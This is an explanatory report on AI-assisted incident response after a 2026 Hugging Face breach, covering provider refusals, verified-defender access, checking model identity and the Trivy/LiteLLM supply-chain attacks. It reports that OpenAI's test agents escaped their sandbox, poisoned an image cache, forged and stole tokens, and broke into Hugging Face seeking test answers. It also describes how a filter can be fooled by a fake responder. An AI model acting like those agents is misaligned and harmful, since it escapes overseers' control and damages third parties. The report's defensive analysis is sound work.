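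In its disclosure, Hugging Face wrote only that it ran GLM 5.2 "on our own infrastructure". It did not describe the machines, say whether they were separate from the clusters the intruder had entered, or explain who could log in to them. The published summary of its later timeline doesn't describe them either. Lee wrote that the team ran the model "locally", which doesn't specify which network it was on.

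The question matters because of how far the intruder got. OpenAI reports that its models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster. The credentials they collected included some for the company's VPN (the private network that staff use to connect remotely), several public cloud environments, code repositories and the company messaging platform. Each of these could matter to an in-house model:

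- **VPN:** The models used stolen VPN credentials to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, and so got past the network restrictions on its code repositories. A model server that trusted every machine on the VPN would have trusted this one too.
- **Cloud accounts:** Hugging Face uses public clouds, so "our own infrastructure" could include rented machines. With enough permissions, a stolen cloud credential can stop, copy or change a rented machine.
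- **Code repositories:** The intruder changed one private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, though nobody merged it. If the analysis tools had come from a repository like that, the team would have needed to check them first.
- **Messaging:** If the team had posted the model's findings in the company chat, the intruder might have been able to read them.

No public evidence suggests that the intruder reached the machines that ran GLM 5.2. The team rebuilt compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. If it did so before the analysis, the risk was much smaller, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the order of events. This intruder was looking for answers to a test and had little reason to mislead investigators, but a spy or an extortionist might have had a reason to.

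One advantage of a hosted model is that an intruder with full control of a customer's network still can't alter the model on the provider's machines. The intruder can, however, steal the account, forge the logs or tamper with the laptop on which a responder reads the answers. The advantage also depends on the provider being separate from the incident. In July, OpenAI's own models were the intruders, and they also broke into part of the company's research infrastructure, although OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

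An organization that wants the same separation in-house has to build it before the breach. It could extend the forensic rule about known-good tools to the model by storing the weights and serving software offline and running them on a machine that never joins the company network. The machine would need its own accounts, with no link to the company login, and responders would copy evidence onto it without giving it a connection back to the affected systems. This is slower than starting the model on a spare production server, but that server may accept the same administrator credentials as the machines under investigation, and an attacker who has those credentials could then reach the model too.

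### Why providers refuse, and what it costs

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that hosted models are dangerous to depend on during an attack. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code "or getting your account flagged". A flag could be worse than a refusal, since the team might lose the account for every other task. Delangue runs a business built on open models and has opposed restrictions on them, but other defenders make the same complaint. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, defenders lose time they can't get back with every refusal, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the incident helped make the strongest case yet that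 unequal access to models is hurting security.

Honest and dishonest requests to a provider can look identical. If an intruder's malicious program fails halfway through, the intruder could paste the program and its error messages into a chat, claim to be a responder, and ask what the program does and why it stopped. A real responder who found the program would send almost the same text. A filter that checks only the text has to allow both requests or block both.

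The US government had also been pressing providers to make their filters stricter. In June 2026, a month before the breach, it used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models after reports that people could get around one model's cyber guardrails. Forlini reports that it also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its guardrails. A provider that loosened its filters to help responders would have risked losing permission to sell the model.

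In a post that Forlini quotes, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, concluded from the case that restricting American models on work that Chinese ones will do anyway only makes the United States less competitive. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers.

Who is right depends on what a refusal keeps from an attacker. Anyone with enough hardware could have used GLM 5.2 to analyse the same log, so blocking that analysis on hosted models gave little protection and delayed Hugging Face. Sacks's argument is strong for tasks like this. It doesn't apply to tasks that only the strongest hosted models can do, such as finding some new vulnerabilities, because refusing those may deny an attacker something they can't get elsewhere. A filter has to tell the two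 kinds of task apart from the text of a request, which may not show the difference.

The breach is also evidence for safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without the cyber safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible because thousands of intrusive commands are easier to detect than one ambiguous question.

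### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer programmes that check a customer's identity and then relax the guardrails for security work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the aim as reducing friction for defenders while still preventing data theft, malware creation and unauthorized testing. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published about a month after the breach, OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

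OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and its Blue tier is meant for most defenders. Anthropic's equivalent is the Defense Access tier described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. These were the main terms in early December 2026:

| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Covers incident response | Yes | Yes |
| Time to a decision | Target of two days | None stated |
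| After approval | Automatic on smaller plans; an administrator must assign it on business and developer accounts | Off until an administrator enables it and, in most cases, the user turns it on for the request |
| Models with relaxed guardrails | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Storage of requests | Required, with some exemptions | Approval does not include an exemption from storage |
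| Work for clients | Needs a separate approval, which takes about a week | Not allowed for customers or outside users; a partner programme exists |

Two days is fast for an identity check, but a breach can spread sooner. OpenAI reports that its models went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face finished its log analysis in hours. A team that applied on discovering such an intrusion could easily still be waiting for approval when it most needed the model. Some approvals come sooner. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved three hours after a block, but this was one person with a public record of security research, under an earlier version of the programme.

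A breach can also make the application harder. Anthropic requires an owner or administrator of the account to apply, with the organization's registration details and proof of the applicant's identity. The organization must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. An organization that has just lost control of its accounts may be unable to attest to this honestly. Anthropic sends its decision by email, which the intruder may be reading.

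Organizations can avoid most of these delays by getting approved in advance, which both companies allow. But they can't set up hosted access once and leave it until a crisis, because an API key that expires within seven days will probably have stopped working by the time of the breach. Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026 and recommends that programs prove their identity with short-lived credentials instead. This makes a stolen credential far less useful, which matters because a thief with access to a verified account can use a less restricted model. It may also tie access to the organization's own identity system, which an intruder may control.

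The programmes don't remove every refusal, and both providers warn that approved customers may still be blocked on legitimate work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as developing chains of exploits, with the usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. A specialized model in the more restricted Red tier completed 95%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still makes it refuse. The test didn't cover log analysis, so it doesn't show how often a responder with Blue would still be refused.

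A customer can also lose access, or never qualify for it. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it removed some individual users' access because of an error in its own verification process. Individual users who have lost their security keys must wait 48 hours to recover an account, even with a valid recovery key. The wait makes it harder for an impostor to take over a verified account, but it also delays a responder in the middle of an incident.

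Many organizations call in a specialist firm after a breach, and that firm may need its AI provider's permission to use a model for client work. If Anthropic has approved a firm's access for the firm's own systems, the firm needs a separate approval to use that access for clients. OpenAI lets users work on systems that someone else owns if they have explicit authorization, but forbids them from extending Daybreak to customers. A firm that analyses a client's logs should therefore ask which rule applies before it takes the case.

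Smaller organizations may get verified access only through someone else's product. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes more than 35 products and services from partners, and a pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports thousands of US public bodies, including schools and hospitals. A school that uses one of these products doesn't have to run a model on its own processors or apply for access itself. But it has to trust the product's maker as well as OpenAI, and it may not know which model the product uses.

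Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's programme, according to Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*. Hugging Face advised defenders to vet a capable model in advance and have it ready on infrastructure they control. Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on Hugging Face's site. Lee likewise argued that an organization's fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

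Hosted models are worth testing the same way. A team can take the logs and malicious code from an old incident, remove any working credentials, and submit them through the account it expects to use in an emergency. If the provider blocks the request, the team can apply for access, appeal or choose another model before a real incident.

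## Proving which model is running

An organization that has prepared a model for a breach still needs to know, when one happens, that it is running that model. The name on the screen is poor evidence because it usually comes from a text file that anyone with access to the disk could have edited. There are better kinds of evidence, but each proves less than its name suggests.

### Digests

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single parameter of a model changes about half of the digest's bits. An attacker who can only guess would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits, to make a different file with the same digest.

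A dishonest publisher could try to make a harmless file and a harmful one that share a digest. This is easier than matching the digest of an existing file, but it still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far out of reach. Researchers have made different files that share a digest under SHA-1, an older method, so SHA-1 is unsuitable for identifying a model.

A matching digest shows that a file is identical to the one somebody recorded, so the check is reliable only if the record is. Many download pages show a digest beside the file. This catches a damaged download, but an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the digest too.

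### A check from start to finish

Suppose a hospital's security team chooses an open-weight model in March and suffers a breach in October. In March, the team downloads an exact version of the model on a clean machine. It downloads the model again over a different connection and compares the two copies, which would reveal tampering on one connection but not at the library that supplied both. Then it computes a digest for every file that can affect the answers:

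| Part | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the parameters set during training | Replace the model or add hidden behaviour |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the model processes, and back | Garble particular words, such as an attacker's address |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, questions and evidence in the format the model expects | Add an instruction to every question |
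| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and limits, and sometimes names code to run | Cut long logs short or start the attacker's program |
| Serving software, libraries and drivers | Load the model and return its answers | Change the evidence on its way in or the answers on their way out |

Checking only the weights would miss changes to the other files that affect how the model behaves. The weights take up nearly all of the space, but an attacker could leave them alone and edit a chat template of a few hundred words.

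The team puts all the digests in a list and computes the digest of the list, a string of 64 characters. A change to any file would change its digest in the list, and therefore this string. The team prints the string and locks it in a safe. It stores the list, the files and the checking program on a write-protected drive, with a second copy in another building. It also asks the model twenty questions about an old incident and saves the answers.

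In October, a responder takes a workstation that has never joined the hospital's network, starts it from read-only media and connects the drive. The responder first compares the digest of the list with the paper copy. The checking program then recomputes the digest of every file and reports any that are changed, missing or extra. Extra files matter because some serving software loads whatever it finds in the model's folder. Checking a model as large as GLM 5.2, about 1,500 gigabytes, takes 25 minutes on a drive that reads a gigabyte per second and more than two hours on an ordinary hard disk at a fifth of that speed.

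If everything matches except the configuration file, the cause may be innocent. A colleague could have raised a limit and forgotten to update the list, for example. The responder doesn't need to find the cause during the breach. They can use the second copy of the file if its digest matches, and keep the altered one as evidence to examine later.

The responder then loads the model from the drive that passed the check, with the network disconnected because the serving software might otherwise download a newer, unchecked component. Finally, the responder asks the model the same twenty questions it answered in March. If the answers are much worse, an accelerator (the specialized chip that does most of a model's calculations) may be faulty, which no digest would show.

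The team now knows that it is running the files it stored in March. If those files already contained a backdoor, they would still match, which a later section covers. The check depends on the workstation, the read-only media, the paper and the people who handled them. This trusted computing base is small, and no part of it was connected to the hospital's network when the intruder arrived.

### A trusted name with the wrong contents

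In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a system that relied on names. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, the agents could fetch software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory kept local copies of container images, which package a program with the other software it needs. People usually refer to an image by its tag, a readable name that points to a particular image.

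Beginning on 9 July, agents placed their own image in an outside account and sent Artifactory a specially crafted request. A previously unknown flaw made Artifactory interpret the request differently when deciding where to fetch the image and where to store it. As a result, it fetched the agents' image and stored it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a set of hacking tests. The agents were trying to get OpenAI's test system to start their image as the target they were supposed to break into, which would have given them control of the target. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that any other task downloaded or ran the false image.

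When container software requests an image by tag, whoever controls the lookup can choose which image it receives. The software can also request an image by its digest, compute the digest of what arrives and refuse anything that differs. The agents' image had different contents and therefore a different digest, so a check against a known-good record would have caught it, whichever flaw had put it in the cache.

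The record has to come from outside the cache, however. If the test system had looked up the trusted name's current digest in Artifactory, it would have received the digest of the agents' image, which would have matched the image being checked. The record's date matters too, because agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and a digest copied from it a few days later might already have been false. The machine that makes the comparison also has to be secure. On 19 July, agents took full control of a machine that one of the containers ran on, and they could have switched off a check running on that machine.

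Another attack in the same incident shows why a responder should compare digests before any program tries to open the model. On 13 July, agents had Artifactory fetch a Ruby package. Artifactory unpacked part of it before verifying that this was safe, which let the agents run commands on the server. Some older formats for model weights carry a similar risk, because loading the file can run code hidden in it.

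### Signatures and public logs

The hospital's record begins in March and can't show that the files were genuine then. A signature from the publisher can help, because an intruder who controls only the download site can't produce one.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool. The tool computes a digest for each file in a model's folder, collects the digests in a list and signs the list, so one signature covers the weights, tokenizer and configuration. The serving software usually comes from someone else and needs its own signature.

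A publisher who signs with a permanent key has to guard it for years. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids this by using a new key each time. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to the new key for about ten minutes. The signer then signs the file and discards the key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. Each new state of the log has a digest that depends on all earlier entries, so others can detect whether an entry has been removed or changed. Proof of the log entry can accompany the signature, so a responder can check it offline.

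Anyone with an email account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so the checker must specify whose signature to expect. If a thief signs a model using the publisher's account, the signature will still pass. The signing will also leave an entry in a public log, which the publisher can find by monitoring the log, but customers may have downloaded the model by then.

Events at OpenAI show two other ways signatures fail. Artifactory used signed tokens to establish what each user was allowed to do. On 26 June, an agent submitted a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and Artifactory returned a new token with a valid signature instead of rejecting the forgery. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign tokens, so a valid signature no longer proved that Artifactory had issued a token. Six days later, agents built on a different model found the key material in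 Artifactory's cache, where the earlier agents had left it, and made themselves administrators again.

Signatures also give no protection if the software accepts unsigned files. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, warns about this problem in *Securing the Agentic Future* when discussing the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The protocol's rules on signing packages are inconsistent, so an agent may load an unsigned tool each time it starts.

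### Build records and bills of materials

An attacker may alter a program during the build, when software turns source code into the finished program, and the publisher may then sign it without knowing. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a program was built. The record gives the version of the source code, the build service and the digest of the result. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the service also protects its signing key from the programs it builds.

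With such a record, the hospital could confirm that its serving software was built from the public source code. The record wouldn't show that the code was harmless, and a compromised build service could write a false record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running models in protected hardware, therefore recommends reproducible builds, in which two parties build the same source code separately and compare the results. This works only if every step, including packaging, gives an identical result, but it removes the need to trust any single build service.

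Customers can't check a large model's build record by repeating the training and comparing the weights. Training would cost far too much, and small differences in the order of calculations would probably produce different weights anyway. Customers therefore have to rely on the developer's word that the record is accurate, though a signature at least shows which developer issued it.

An AI bill of materials lists what a product contains, such as the original model, the datasets used to train it, software libraries and any adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behaviour). Two common formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful when a supplier announces a breach, as in the Trivy and LiteLLM compromise covered in the next section, because a team can search it for the affected component. But suppliers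 write these lists themselves and can leave things out. A list also doesn't show that the installed product matches it, unless it includes digests and somebody compares them with those of the installed files.

### Attestation of the machine and its accelerator

An intruder who controls the operating system can leave every file intact and change the answers in memory. Attestation is meant to reveal what a machine is actually running, and it works roughly as follows:

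1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes the digest of the next layer before handing over control. A security chip stores these measurements so that later software can add to them but not rewrite them.
2. The person checking sends the machine a random number.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the random number, which shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
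4. The checker verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values.

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this environment keeps data and code intact even if the operating system is compromised.

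But the attested program may not be the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a small program that starts inside the protected area and then loads the weights. The same program can load many different models, so even a flawless report on it may not identify which model is answering. Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues described earlier, solves this problem by combining the digests of the agent, the model and any adapters into one attested identity.

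The accelerator is a separate chip, so a report on the main processor doesn't automatically cover it. Some recent accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can encrypt their data and produce their own reports. With others, the operator has to attach the accelerator to the processor's protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Their paper also treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the links between accelerators out of scope. The security of those links would matter a great deal for an uncompressed model as large as GLM 5.2, which would need at least nineteen 80-gigabyte H100s.

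Physical access is another weakness. RAND repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof even against someone with physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack, TEE.fail, that contradicts the claim. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the memory traffic of protected Intel and AMD servers and extracted attestation keys, which let them forge reports. Omega is not designed to defend against physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a hospital that keeps its machine in a locked room and faces an intruder on the network, but it leaves a larger gap when the machine belongs to a provider, whose staff can reach the hardware.

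### Hosted models

A customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, so it can't compute their digest. The provider returns a model name with each answer, but the name is no better evidence than the image's tag in OpenAI's cache. Asking the model doesn't help either, since models often get their own names wrong and a provider could instruct a substitute to give the expected name.

A provider or reseller might substitute a cheaper model, compress the weights to serve more customers, or install an update without announcing it. The contract may allow some of this, but any tests the response team ran before the change were of a different model.

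Outsiders can look for substitution by comparing answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, presented in 2025, Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services and to copies of Meta's open-weight Llama models that they ran themselves. They tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Of the 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. It couldn't show whether a provider had compressed the model, changed its settings or done something else.

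*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines harder cases. Tests based only on a model's text output had trouble detecting slightly compressed models and providers that swapped in a different model for only some requests. A provider could also recognize the audit's questions and send those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word worked better, but many providers don't reveal them.

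These audits need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which the public doesn't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT. A customer can instead ask a closed model a fixed set of questions, save the answers, and repeat the questions at the start of an incident. A large difference in the answers would show that something has changed, but matching answers would be weaker evidence that nothing has. This is especially true if the provider sends one request in ten to another model, because the test could miss the substitution and that model could then answer the team's most important question.

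A fault in the serving system can also make the right model give wrong answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different kind of request. Checking the weights' digest would not have revealed these bugs.

Substitution can happen at the customer's end too. An intruder who controls a responder's laptop can install a false certificate, intercept the connection to the provider and return answers from another model. No audit of the provider would find this, so a team that relies on a hosted model still needs to reach it from a clean laptop.

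Confidential inference offers stronger evidence. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, and the customer's software checks an attestation report before sending anything. The software then encrypts the logs so that only the protected program can read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that customers who can't check the program themselves have to trust the model's owner as well as the company that runs the hardware.

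The report has to include a digest of the weights to prove which model is running. The provider can publish this digest while keeping the weights secret. The customer could then confirm that the running model is the one it tested earlier. The customer could connect the model to a published safety evaluation only if the evaluator had recorded the same digest.

Speed may not be the main obstacle, since Bodea and colleagues report that Omega, running on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 accelerators, performs about as well as systems without these protections. Responders also need to be able to interpret attestation reports, which the Confidential Computing Consortium wants governments to help standardize across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia.

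### Weaknesses in some cryptography

Signatures, including those on attestation reports, depend on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithm or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

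Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

Specialists disagree about which algorithms are affected. The NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the list might look the same without any new attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare,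 had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, according to a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Prince knew more than the other two, but he may have been advising caution rather than describing the findings.

Which model checks are at risk depends on whether Valsorda or Prince is right. Sigstore's standard tools and Intel's attestation reports have normally used P-256 signatures, while AMD's and Nvidia's reports use P-384. If Valsorda is right and an attack becomes practical, someone could forge an Intel report, or sign a substitute model in a publisher's name without stealing a key. If Prince's assumption is correct, the AMD and Nvidia reports are also at risk. The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right, and nobody has publicly shown that any of these forgeries is possible.

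None of the three suggests that SHA-256 digests are affected. The companies' announcement gives some indirect evidence that they are not, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, SLH-DSA, can be built from SHA-256. A practical way to make a second file with a given digest would probably have undermined that standard too. This inference rests on one sentence in a short announcement, so it is far from confirmation.

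If the hash function remains secure, the hospital's check in October would still work even if attackers could forge any digital signature, because the responder compares the files' digests with digests recorded on paper. The download in March is more exposed because it relied on signatures and encrypted connections to show that the files were genuine. An organization that hasn't yet recorded its digests therefore has a reason to do so soon, before such an attack becomes practical.

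Publishers can also move to post-quantum signatures, though these have had less testing. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the algorithms are all relatively new. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No production system used HAWK, and it is not one of the standards that the two companies call unaffected. A publisher can reduce the risk by signing each model with both an old method and a new one. The checking software must require both signatures, since an attacker would otherwise need to forge only the weaker one.

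Old certificates cause a similar problem. Hurst warns that adding a new root certificate, which a system uses to decide which other certificates to trust, doesn't protect a computer that still accepts a forgeable old one. Hardware may be harder to fix, and Hurst suggests asking vendors, before buying a device, how to change the algorithm it uses to verify its firmware. A customer who learns that this requires replacing the board can still choose another product.

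## What a supplier's breach says about an AI tool

A digest or signature can show that an organization has the file its supplier released. But if attackers control the supplier's release process, that file may be malicious. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organization's requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. In the first attack, in March, the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

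### How the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically each time they build a new version. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

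On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers targeted trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs the scanner in other projects' builds. Users usually request it by version tag, and the attackers pointed 76 of its 77 tags at malicious code. They also changed all seven tags of a related step, setup-trivy, and released a malicious version, 0.69.4, of the scanner. The altered trivy-action stole passwords and keys from the build machine and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

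The Trivy team removed the malicious files it knew about, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published two more malicious versions as container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy images, including the one tagged "latest", during a period of more than three days.

LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that turned this into a breach of their company. All the build steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and nobody had pinned Trivy to a specific version. The build script installed the newest Trivy every time without checking a digest, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*. If it installed version 0.69.4,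 as JFrog says, the attackers probably stole the credentials on 19 March. Aqua Security published guidance for defenders the next day, but the stolen credentials still worked on 24 March.

At 10:39 UTC that day, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and they uploaded 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They apparently bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded the packages directly, so the public source code remained clean. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody started the gateway.

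Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and is the best source because PyPI hosted the packages and quarantined them. PyPI received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If LiteLLM's figure were right, the packages would already have been gone by then.

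The table uses Aqua Security's and Docker's times for Trivy. For LiteLLM, it adds PyPI's duration to the upload time.

| Component | Exposure in March 2026 (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19th, 17:43 to 20th, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19th, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4, the scanner itself | 19th, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | 19th, 18:24 to 23rd, 01:36 | 3 days 7 hours |
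| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24th, 10:39 to about 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |

Users downloaded the two LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with the usual rate of about 1,700 installations per minute and estimated that 40–50% of installations used whatever version was newest.

### Why a sound model didn't help

The attackers didn't need to alter any AI model. An organization could have chosen an excellent model and checked every digest and still lost its credentials, because the gateway in front of the model was malicious. The organization's trusted computing base included the gateway and everything that could change it, such as Trivy, which many LiteLLM users had probably never heard of.

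LiteLLM's build system gave the scanner access to publishing credentials that a scan doesn't need. People tend to think of a security scanner as protection and may not ask what it could do if it were malicious. The malicious scanner could not have stolen the credentials if it had run in a separate environment without them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that a gateway holds the most valuable keys in an organization's AI systems because it connects to all the providers. During a breach, one of those keys may belong to a verified-defender account. The gateway also handles every question and answer. LiteLLM describes the March malware as a credential stealer, but an attacker who can run code in a gateway could also read the evidence responders send or change the answers they receive.

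Some gateways are easy to enter even without a supplier's breach. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

### The October release had a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and signed container images. These changes addressed the weaknesses that had let the attackers in.

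On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). A customer who checked an image's signature would have found it valid.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all the company's repositories. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but nobody had given them one with fewer permissions.

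The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers, used the owner's token to switch off a restriction, and pointed the release process at a malicious repository. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another.

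Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

The two attacks call for different precautions. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its build used fixed versions of its components. In October, popular image tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images for a time. An organization that trusted the official image because of the March attack could have installed the malware in October.

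### From an advisory to a decision

A security advisory describes what happened to a product, but the customer still has to work out what happened on its own machines. During a breach, it may have to do this while depending on the product.

Suppose that at 11:30 UTC on 24 March, two security teams each built a log-analysis tool that used LiteLLM. One team had pinned LiteLLM, meaning that its installation file specified version 1.82.6 and the package's digest. The other team's file listed LiteLLM without a version or digest.

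| | Pinned to a digest | Unpinned |
|---|---|---|
| Version installed at 11:30 | 1.82.6, which LiteLLM later checked and found clean | A malicious version |
| If the library sends a different file | The installation stops | The installation continues |
| Credentials to replace | None because of this package | All that the machine could reach |
| What to do with the machine | Keep using it | Isolate it, preserve the evidence and rebuild it |

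The installed version is better evidence than the installation time, especially when the published times disagree. An installation at 12:30 would have been safe by LiteLLM's 40-minute figure but could have been malicious by PyPI's timeline. LiteLLM itself tells customers to check anything they installed before 16:00. If a team can't find out which version it installed, it should use the widest published window, since checking a clean machine does much less harm than leaving a stolen credential in use. The team should also search for LiteLLM inside other products, because an agent framework may install the gateway without the team asking for it.

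Naming a version gives weaker protection than naming a digest. A version number would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, because the attackers published new versions and left the old ones alone. But attackers altered trivy-action's existing version tags, so a project that had used the same tag for years could suddenly receive malicious code. GitHub's release page still showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security therefore recommends using the full hash of the exact change, which works like a digest. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for recording installed Python packages, saves version numbers but no digests.

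The digest must also predate the attack, as with OpenAI's image cache. StepSecurity found a correct SHA-256 digest for the malicious file in the inventory that came with LiteLLM 1.82.8. A team that first pinned LiteLLM at noon on 24 March could have recorded the malicious package's digest, and every later check would have passed.

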